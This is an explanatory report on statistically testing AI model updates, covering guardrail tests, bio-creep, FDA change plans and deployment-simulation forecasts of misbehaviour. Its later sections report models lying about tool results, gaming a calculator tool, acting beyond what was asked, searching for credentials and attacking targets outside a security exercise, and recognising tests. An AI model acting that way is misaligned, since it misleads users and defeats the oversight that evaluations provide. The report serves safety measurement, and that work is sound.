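| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | Significant evidence that d > −m on every one |
| Deterioration | Share of users with a crash | No significant evidence of harm on any |
| Quality | Whether the groups have the planned sizes | No significant sign of a faulty experiment |

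Success metrics need a superiority test, which determines whether the data rule out "no improvement". Guardrails need a non-inferiority test, which determines whether the data rule out a loss as large as the margin. Spotify also checks every success and guardrail metric for deterioration.

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that any loss is smaller than a set margin, so finding no significant loss is not enough to pass it. Suppose the incumbent behaves acceptably in 180 of 200 conversations and the candidate in 170 of 200. The difference is −5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −11.5 to +1.5. Since the interval includes zero, the developer could report no significant loss. But the data do not rule out a loss of 11 points, so the candidate fails a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. A small, noisy experiment makes non-inferiority harder to prove, even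 though it is more likely to find no significant loss.

With a large experiment, a candidate can be non-inferior and significantly worse at the same time. If the interval runs from −1.5 to −0.5 and the margin is 2, the candidate is worse, but by less than the margin. Spotify's deterioration test would stop this candidate. Schultzberg and colleagues recommend running both non-inferiority and deterioration tests on guardrails, partly because experimenters sometimes set their margins too wide.

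### Error rates for the whole decision

A developer can release an update that should have failed or hold back one that should have passed. Statisticians write α for the accepted risk of the first error and β for the second. The chance of approving a good update, 1 − β, is the power of the test. Companies often aim for an α of 5% and a power of 80%, but those figures usually describe one test on one metric, and the error rates for the whole decision can be very different.

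If a gain on any one success metric is enough to count an update as an improvement, each extra success metric raises the chance that a worthless update passes. With five independent success metrics and an α of 5% for each, at least one shows a false gain about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Dividing α by the number of success metrics, which gives 1% each, keeps the overall risk at or below 5%.

Guardrails do not need this correction. Suppose that an update really does lower privacy by more than the margin. The developer can release it only if the privacy test passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding other guardrails cannot raise that probability, because the update has to pass them as well:

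P(all guardrails pass) ≤ P(privacy passes) ≤ α.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is that at least one guardrail metric has worsened by its margin or more, and the developer rejects it only if every metric passes its own test.

The problem with many guardrails is power. Take a harmless candidate that changes none of ten guardrails. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, the candidate passes all ten with a probability of

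0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. The developer would hold back nearly nine out of ten harmless updates. With 20 independent guardrails, the chance of passing would be about 1%.

Proposition 3.1 of the Spotify paper gives corrections for both kinds of error. With S success metrics and G guardrails, it requires:

- a significance level of α/S for each success metric
- a significance level of α for each guardrail
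- a power of 1 − β/(G + 1) for every test

The last term has G + 1 because a good update can fail any of the G guardrails or show no gain on the success metrics. The chance of at least one of these failures is at most β, even if they never overlap. With ten guardrails and a β of 20%, each test needs a power of about 98.2%. A good update then passes all ten guardrails about 83% of the time if the guardrail tests are independent. For a given metric, raising the power from 80% to 98.2% requires about 2.3 times as many users.

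These corrections cover success metrics and guardrails. Schultzberg and colleagues derive a slightly stricter power requirement for the full rule, which also includes deterioration and quality tests. They simulated 100,000 experiments for each of several settings, with five success metrics, five guardrails, and two metrics each for deterioration and quality. The table shows how often the full rule approved an update that improved every success metric and harmed nothing.

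| Correction | Independent metrics | Almost perfectly correlated metrics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 61.8% |
| Significance levels only | 32.3% | 75.6% |
| Significance levels and power | 85.9% | 95.2% |

Of updates that changed nothing, the uncorrected rule approved up to 11.3%, depending on how the metrics were correlated, and the fully corrected rule approved at most 4.5%. The corrected design recruits more users than it needs when metrics move together, because its sample size is set for the case in which they do not. Behavioural categories often correlate, so a developer may need fewer users than the formula suggests.

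The higher power requirement also gives experimenters a reason to leave guardrails out. Schultzberg and colleagues report that Spotify's teams hesitate to include metrics that need very large samples. If people still look at the omitted metrics before deciding, the calculated error rates no longer describe the actual decision.

### Choosing a margin

The margin has a large effect on the size of the experiment. For a guardrail with a pass rate p, the number of independent conversations needed in each group is approximately

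n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / m²,

where z₁ and z₂ depend on α and the power. With a pass rate of 90%, an α of 5%, a power of 80% and a margin of 2 points, each group needs about 2,800 conversations. Halving the margin to 1 point raises this to about 11,100. Teams that want quick results therefore have a reason to choose wide margins.

The cost of an experiment doesn't determine how much harm is acceptable, though. On a system with 10 million conversations a day, a margin of 0.1 percentage points permits almost 10,000 more failures daily. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the failures are, who they harm and what the update improves. The developer can use statistics to calculate how large a sample will detect a given loss, but someone still has to decide which losses to accept.

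In drug trials, statisticians can base the margin on the known benefit of an existing drug over a placebo, since a new drug that loses all of that benefit would be no better than the placebo. They must still decide how much of the benefit is acceptable to lose. Developers of AI assistants seldom have a comparable measurement of what honesty or privacy is worth to their users.

*Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) suggests that a central board decide how much loss to accept when a company launches updates that appear to have no effect. The company then has to declare how much it will give up for faster development. The method uses expected loss, which accounts for the uncertainty of a result. For example, if the estimated change is zero with a standard error of 1 point, and gains count as zero, the expected loss is about 0.4 points. For several metrics, the board can limit a weighted sum of expected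 losses, but it then has to decide how much a loss on one metric counts relative to a loss on another.

### How small losses add up

A margin limits the loss from one update, but it doesn't limit the total loss over many updates if each new version becomes the reference for the next. Suppose that a developer knows every score exactly and allows a loss of up to 2 points on honesty per update. Five updates could take the score from 90 to 88, 86, 84, 82 and then 80. Each loss is within the margin, but the total loss is 10 points.

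With measured scores, a non-inferiority test would rarely approve five updates that each lose exactly the margin, because each would have only a 5% chance of passing. Updates with smaller losses are more likely to pass. If the standard error is 0.25 points and the margin is 2 points, an update that loses 1 point passes about 99% of the time. Ten such updates lose 10 points in total, the same as five updates that each lose 2 points.

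Spotify's deterioration test would stop most of these, since a loss four times the standard error is easy to detect. It helps less in smaller experiments. With a standard error of 0.8 points, about a third of candidates that lose 1 point pass the non-inferiority test, and the deterioration test catches none of them, because any estimate high enough to pass the first test is too high to count as a significant loss. A developer who tries several such candidates will probably find one that passes both tests.

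Automated research can make the problem worse by producing updates faster. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a system that proposes and tests changes to a recommender system and adds each accepted change to the version that later candidates must beat. A change accepted by luck therefore distorts later comparisons. The study replayed past decisions with a minimum gain of 0.001, about the interquartile range of the candidates' results. Some candidates that passed on the main score failed because they harmed protected metrics.

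### Bio-creep in medical software

Researchers who study drug trials call this gradual loss bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved, a series of approvals can end with a drug that is clearly worse than the first.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) investigated whether the same could happen with software updates. One of their examples is ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It flagged 87% of the patients with a suspected blockage (its sensitivity) and left 89% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

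They call an update acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and superior on at least one. This resembles a Pareto improvement, except that it tolerates losses within the margin. In their simulations, the margin was 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. They compared six policies:

- **Fixed:** Keep the first model and approve no updates.
- **Blind:** Approve every update.
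- **Baseline:** Test each update against the first model.
- **Reset:** Test each update against the latest approved model.
- **BAC (bad approval count):** Test each update against every model approved so far, and limit the expected number of bad approvals.
- **BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios):** Use the same comparisons as BAC, but allow more room for error after a model has proved superior to the previous benchmark.

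A bad approval is the approval of a model that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved model. The BAC policy limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over 15 rounds. Each new set of tests uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again once the tests are more than 15 rounds old. Otherwise, the allowance would run out and the policy could hardly approve anything.

In a simulation designed to provoke bio-creep, a manufacturer proposed models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the current model, but two in a row made both measures 1.25 points worse. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. In a third, each proposal was 4 points better than the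 current model on both measures.

| Policy | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Alternating quality: final sensitivity | Large improvements: average sensitivity over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Blind | Not reported | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

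When quality declined steadily, the Reset policy approved about nine updates on average. Sensitivity fell by 7.3 points and specificity fell from 78.7% to 71.9%, even though nearly every update had passed a proper test. Comparing each update with the first model prevented this loss but failed when quality alternated, because a declining model could still beat the poor first one. Developers who use a fixed reference version therefore have to replace it after real improvements.

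BAC and BABR did well in both simulations because they required a candidate to be non-inferior to the best approved version as well as the latest. In the honesty example, such a rule would allow the fall from 90 to 88 but reject the next fall, to 86, because 86 would also be compared with the original 90.

The extra caution delays good updates. Feng and colleagues conclude that these policies control bio-creep without a substantial loss of power, and the final models in the simulations support this. When a manufacturer kept retraining one model on more and more data, every policy that allowed updates reached a sensitivity of about 95%. But the average over the period was 82.5% under BAC and 92.2% under Blind, so patients would have had the weaker model for longer under BAC.

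Both policies also assume that the comparison between two models stays much the same over time. In a simulation where the better model changed from one period to the next, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for a model that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses shifting data. Such shifts matter for AI assistants too, because people's use of them changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could conduct a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

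### Planned updates under US medical rules

In the United States, makers of medical software can agree with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance on how they will change a device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), applies to devices with AI software. It recommends a plan with three parts: the intended modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application for each.

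The FDA's December 2024 guidance, which the current version replaced, describes the approach in detail. A modification is acceptable if the plan specifies it, the manufacturer follows the agreed protocol, and the results meet acceptance criteria set in advance. The manufacturer proposes the criteria and the FDA reviews them. Releasing a modified model that misses its criteria would deviate from the plan and could lead to legal action, because the underlying law is binding even though the guidance is not.

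That law also partly guards against bio-creep. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan. A series of planned updates therefore cannot lower the standard for the next device without another review. But once the FDA clears a modified version through a new application, that version can become the reference.

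An AI assistant is harder to cover with such a plan, because its developer can rarely list in advance everything an update may change. When a medical device relies on an assistant, another company may also control the underlying model. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper sets no policy yet but raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own.

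### Harms that an A/B test can miss

An A/B test measures effects on its chosen metrics, for the assigned users, while it runs. Some harms take longer to appear. It may take months for a user to become dependent on an assistant or lose a skill by relying on it. A test can also overstate the lasting benefit of a new version if people use it more at first out of curiosity. Developers can measure longer-term effects by keeping a small random group on the old version for months, but this means paying to run two versions and withholding any improvements from that group.

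Detecting changes in rare harms requires very large samples. Suppose that an update doubles the rate of a serious failure from 1 to 2 in 100,000 conversations. The developer needs about 1.9 million conversations in each group to detect this with 80% power. A large company has that much traffic, but it also has to find the failures. If an LLM judge wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, then a million conversations in each group would produce about 1,000 false alarms per group, alongside about 10 real failures with the incumbent and 20 with the candidate. Random variation in the number of false alarms would hide the difference unless people checked the flagged conversations. If the failure occurred only once in 100 million conversations, most large companies would not have enough traffic to detect a change in a short test.

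Harm to people outside the test may not affect any of the metrics. If a candidate model writes more convincing fraudulent emails, the fraudsters who use it may complete more tasks and come back more often, but their victims are in neither group. Randomising by user also fails to isolate effects that spread between users. If the candidate's users fill a website with false reviews, people in both groups will read them, so comparing the groups will underestimate the harm.

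*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) tests methods that can either choose an update in such cases or abstain. The target is for at most 5% of the updates a method chooses to violate the guardrail. This is stricter than counting violations over all experiments. If a method abstained in 90 of 100 experiments and chose an update that violated the guardrail in 4 of the other 10, its violation rate would be 4% over all experiments but 40% among its choices.

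A larger A/B test does not help when users prefer what is bad for them, because it only measures that preference more precisely. People may rate a flattering answer highly and return for more, even if it encourages a poor decision. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, for example, did well in A/B tests but was sycophantic. A developer can make sycophancy a guardrail metric and have people or an LLM judge score a sample of conversations from both test groups, but only if the developer thought of the harm before the test.

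## Measuring a new version on the traffic of a deployed one

An A/B test exposes real users to the new model, so any harm it detects has already happened. A developer can get some of the same information before release by replaying old conversations and having the new model write the responses. The aim is to estimate each misbehaviour's prevalence, the share of real responses in which it occurs.

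### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their version of this method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the incumbent. For each message, it keeps the conversation up to that point (the prefix) and discards the rest.
2. The candidate writes the next response to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
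3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list of categories, fixes the LLM judge's instructions, and measures how often each category occurs.
5. After release, the same judge marks the candidate's real conversations, and the developer compares the results with the forecast.

r_c(X → Y) is the rate of misbehaviour c when a candidate model X answers prefixes from the traffic of the deployed model Y, and r_c(X) is the rate once X is in use. The developer uses r_c(X → Y) to forecast r_c(X). For example, GPT-5.4 misreported or invented tool results in 198.2 of every 100,000 responses to prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. After release, the rate was 206.8 per 100,000.

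Because the candidate writes only one response per prefix, the simulation can't show how a user would react or how the conversation would continue. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. The sample also covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. It comes from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data to improve models, and it excludes business customers, conversations with file attachments and API traffic.

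### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They made their forecasts for GPT-5.4, in 20 categories, without having seen the production data, but they revised the simulation after the model's release, so some of the final forecasts came after the release. Their forecasts for the two earlier updates were retrospective.

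They compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual safety test, the set of difficult prompts described earlier. This test covers only categories of disallowed content, such as hate and sexual content. Across the three updates, the real rate in these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

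The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of the five concerned extremism, where no model had failed any difficult prompt, so the usual test could not detect any change. This is a real weakness of a test that has become too easy, but it also means that much of the simulation's lead comes from one category.

A forecast of "no change", which assumes that the candidate will misbehave as often as the incumbent, was harder to beat. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

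| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Its forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, was too low by a factor of 21. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8. But this comparison favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast is wrong by at least that factor in all 11, and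 a developer does not know before release which categories will change that much.

The average result also depends on how the categories count. For each category, Williams and colleagues scored a forecast p by

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where N is the number of responses and K the number with the misbehaviour. A lower score is better. Common misbehaviours produce larger differences in this score than rare ones, so a few of them dominate the average. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools and its large loss on fabricated facts nearly cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. If fabricated facts had not been on the list, the simulation would have beaten "no change" on average.

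Across 60 forecasts for the three updates, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation reflects differences between categories, since fabricated facts are far more common than extremism in every version. The typical error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases in 100,000 would typically mean a real rate of about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

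Less evidence supports the audit in the third step. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before that model's release. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT over the period, so they could test the audit's sensitivity on only one case. For GPT-5.4, they found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. They ruled out new kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000 by assuming that the audit notices anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

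### Two sources of error

A forecast can miss because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also having GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own traffic. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

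The first factor compares old conversations with new ones in the same simulated environment, and the second compares the simulation with reality on the same traffic. Most of the largest errors came from the second factor. With a perfect simulated environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the production system, and they have since corrected it.

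This is encouraging for updates like these three, because engineers can make a simulation more realistic but cannot know what people will ask next month. It is weak evidence about a release that adds new tools or attracts different users.

### Variation within one deployment

Even when the model stays the same, its measured rate of misbehaviour changes from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that, across all categories, the median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change from one version to the next. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between versions were larger.

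A developer who compares the old version's last month with the new version's first month could therefore mistake ordinary fluctuation for the effect of an update. But some of the variation within a deployment may come from the developer's own changes. OpenAI changed the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) and made other adjustments while each version was in use.

Chance also affects the measured rate of rare misbehaviour. The GPT-5.2 sample contains about 200,000 conversations from a little over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. The rate for unsafe help with self-harm was 5 in 100,000, which is only one or two cases a week. The weekly count could triple from one to three even if nothing had changed.

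Replaying the same prefixes with both versions avoids comparing different weeks, and so does an A/B test. Williams and colleagues drew their prefixes from the whole previous deployment, but because of the weekly variation they suggested using only the most recent conversations.

### When the mix of conversations changes

A model's overall failure rate depends on its context mix, the shares of different kinds of conversation in its traffic. Suppose people use an assistant for coding and for personal advice. An update lowers the failure rate from 0.10% to 0.08% in coding and from 1.0% to 0.8% in advice. Meanwhile, advice grows from 20% to 50% of traffic.

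| Version and mix | Coding | Advice | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, old mix (80% coding, 20% advice) | 0.10% | 1.0% | 0.28% |
| Candidate, new mix (50% coding, 50% advice) | 0.08% | 0.8% | 0.44% |
| Candidate, old mix | 0.08% | 0.8% | 0.224% |
| Incumbent, new mix | 0.10% | 1.0% | 0.55% |

The overall rate rises from 0.28% to 0.44% even though the candidate fails less often in both kinds of conversation. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare death rates between a country with a young population and one with an old population. They solve it by standardisation, which applies both countries' age-specific death rates to one common population.

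Each figure answers a different question:

- The rise from 0.28% to 0.44% shows how often conversations go wrong now, compared with before the update. A team that has to help the affected users needs this figure.
- The fall from 0.28% to 0.224% shows how the candidate would have done on the conversations people had with the incumbent. Deployment simulation estimates this before release.
- The difference between 0.55% and 0.44% shows how much worse the incumbent would have done on today's conversations. A developer who is thinking of going back to the old version needs this comparison.

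The developer can divide the rise of 0.16 percentage points between the model and the mix in two ways. Both are correct, so the split depends partly on convention. If the calculation changes the model first, the model contributes −0.056 points and the mix +0.216. If it changes the mix first, the model contributes −0.11 points and the mix +0.27.

In this example, the candidate has a lower overall failure rate on either mix because it is better in both contexts. If it were better in one and worse in the other, the result could depend on the mix. Suppose the candidate's failure rate were 0.02% in coding and 1.2% in advice. Its overall failure rate would be lower than the incumbent's on the old mix (0.256% against 0.28%) but higher on the new one (0.61% against 0.55%). The shares of traffic act as weights here, and they change without anyone choosing to change them.

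Whether the new mix counts against the candidate depends on why the mix changed. If students return from their holidays and ask for advice, the extra failures would have occurred with either version. If people ask for more advice because the candidate seems more sympathetic, the update caused the change, and a comparison on the old mix omits one of its effects. An A/B test can distinguish these cases, because any difference in mix between the two groups must be due to the version. An update that leads people to have riskier conversations is not necessarily harmful, since some of them would otherwise have had no advice or worse advice.

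Standardisation also corrects only for differences that the developer has measured. If people start bringing the assistant more serious problems that are still classed as "personal advice", the failure rate in that context can rise even though the model has not become worse. Replaying whole conversations reduces this effect because both versions face the same problems.

### Coding agents

Replaying a chat requires little more than its text. An agent that edits files and runs programs is harder to simulate, because its next step depends on what those programs return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

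Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the tools' replies. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. For each task, a judge had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the imitating model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to online services.

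OpenAI has since used the method in releases. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model appears slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories on internal coding tasks. It treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change, and acted when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this behaviour was of low severity. OpenAI rates severity from 0 to 4, where level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 3 behaviour occurred at a rate of 0.01% for both models.

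For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks with both the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Level 3 | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| Level 4 | None | None |

A difference of 73 to 34 is very unlikely to be chance, and both models worked on the same tasks. The results do not cover outside customers, whose tasks may differ. The change went the other way in one category, with Astra searching for passwords and other credentials more often than its predecessor.

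### Common failures and severe ones

A total that counts every failure equally mostly measures the common ones. In the Astra simulation, about 7,400 tasks had a problem at level 1 or 2, and only 34 had a severe one, at level 3. Doubling the number of severe cases would have raised the total by less than half a per cent.

The developer can instead weight each failure by the harm it does, using the severity weights described earlier. Suppose that a candidate overstates its certainty in 200 of every 100,000 responses, down from 250, and gives dangerous medical advice in 3, up from 2. The total number of failures falls from 252 to 203. But if one piece of dangerous advice does as much harm as 100 overstatements, the weighted total rises from 450 to 500. The candidate is worse by this measure whenever one piece of dangerous advice does more harm than 50 overstatements.

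Severity weights could not have reversed the comparison of the totals for Astra, because flags were rarer at both the lower and the higher severity levels. Checking for such agreement is worthwhile because, when it exists, the developer does not have to defend a particular ratio of weights.

When the levels disagree, the verdict may depend on a few rare cases, which take very large samples to measure, as in A/B tests. OpenAI says its method could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A sample of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. If the developer finds no cases in such a sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, or 300 cases a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. A severity weight cannot correct for this, because an observed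 rate of zero multiplied by any weight is still zero.

A developer can measure rare failures with fewer conversations by sampling risky ones more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose that a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, always in the 1% of traffic in which people discuss dangerous chemicals. Within that 1%, the rate is 1 in 100,000, so a sample of a million conversations would contain about ten cases. The developer multiplies the observed rate by 0.01 to get the overall rate. This estimate is too low if some failures occur outside that 1%. OpenAI has described a related tool called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating.

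Resampling old traffic cannot reveal a failure that depends on something people could not do with the old model. Developers therefore still need scenarios written to provoke severe and rare harms. Such tests can also improve a model's behaviour in deployment. After a long-running internal model caused incidents, OpenAI built tests from those incidents and found that better results on the tests led to safer behaviour in production.

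### Tests that models recognise

Another weakness of tests written to provoke bad conduct is that models can often recognise them as tests. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests, and they searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

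| Measure | Real traffic | Deployment simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Mentions an alignment test in its reasoning | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The classifications seemed to rest mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The few real conversations that looked like tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

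A model that can identify a test when asked does not necessarily think about being tested while working. GPT-5.2 classified nearly all the problems from a mathematics competition as tests but showed metagaming in only 1.5% of them. However, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

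A new version can appear to have improved only because it recognises more test conversations as tests. Suppose the deployed model and the new one both misbehave in 10% of conversations they take for real, and never in those they recognise as tests. If the deployed model recognises 20% of the test conversations and the new one recognises 60%, their measured failure rates are 8% and 4%, although they would behave identically in use.

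Awareness of being tested could affect the results for Astra. In the simulation of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer problems at level 3 than its predecessor. This makes awareness a less likely explanation of the difference, but the check only catches awareness that a model puts into words. Transformer, a news site about AI, points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may be aware of being tested more often than the 9.6% figure suggests.

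Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found signs of awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's responses, depending on how much the model reasoned. It concluded that the low rates of misconduct in its short evaluation were not substantial evidence either way.

A model that recognises a test can also behave worse than it would in use, because it may be careless if it thinks nothing real is at stake. In simulated security exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not yet tell how much this influenced its actions.

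Replaying real conversations is the better method for ordinary chat, where the rates of awareness almost match those in real traffic. For agents, the advantage depends on how convincing the simulated tools are. In the Astra evaluation, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 42.6% of the time, so it still did somewhat better than chance.

### Public conversations as a substitute

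Only the developer has access to its own traffic, but outside evaluators can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the last response in 100,000 of these conversations, then used the results to forecast how often each model would misbehave in real use. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

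*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a misbehaviour that occurs once in 1,000 responses from one that occurs once in 100,000, but they can't show whether an update has made a misbehaviour 30% rarer. Within a category, the models' misbehaviour rates on WildChat had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with their rates in real use.

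The public data worked worst for the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is understandable, because two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Outside evaluators also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error on misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty became much worse.

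A fixed public collection lets evaluators compare different companies' models on the same mix of conversations, so it can serve the same purpose as a standard population in epidemiology. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 whether each response contained anything misaligned. For 11 of these models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to provoke serious misconduct, and the rank correlation was 0.97.

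They offer two explanations. Everyday conduct may reflect a general tendency that also appears in dangerous situations, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday failures such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals. In the second case, the agreement is little evidence about serious misconduct. The result fits the general factor that Petrova and Burden found across models and, like that factor, provides little evidence about how one model changes between versions. The judge might also give higher scores to models from its own company, though replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the order.

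### From the model to the deployed system

Some researchers doubt that tests of a model can support any conclusion about how well it behaves in use. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, describe deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model, S is everything built around it (its instructions, memory, tools and user interface), and C is the context, including the users and the people who supervise the system. They imagine two hospitals that use the same model. In one, it answers a question about a drug interaction directly. In the other, the software makes it ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies first. The model is identical but the behaviour is not, so a test of the model alone cannot determine how either system behaves.

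One paper distinguishes evidence about the model itself, its responses to fixed inputs, its longer interactions with users, and whole deployments. It argues that a claim should be no broader than the evidence for it. Its audit of 16 benchmarks found that most scored only responses. None scored whether a model helps users check its answers, and only one partly covered whether users can steer how it works.

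The formula is hard to dispute, but a developer comparing two versions may not need to know B. If S and C stay the same, the developer only needs to know how B changes when the new model replaces the old one. A test in one setting would then be a good guide to other settings, provided the surrounding software affects both models similarly.

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested this assumption with three models and four sets of instructions. Two people who did not know which instructions a model had received scored 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 for how well the answers helped a user verify them. Instructions to support verification raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets. The gap between the two models could be 0.09 or 1.67 points, depending on the instructions. This is direct evidence that the software around a model can change a comparison.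 But there were only about 15 transcripts for each combination, and the models come from different companies and generations. Two successive versions of one model would probably respond to the instructions more similarly.

OpenAI's results support the argument in some respects. The difficult prompts, a typical test of responses to fixed inputs, predicted the direction of change in only 16 of 27 cases, not much better than chance. The largest forecasting errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one, which is a difference in S. WildChat worked worst where the context, C, had changed most.

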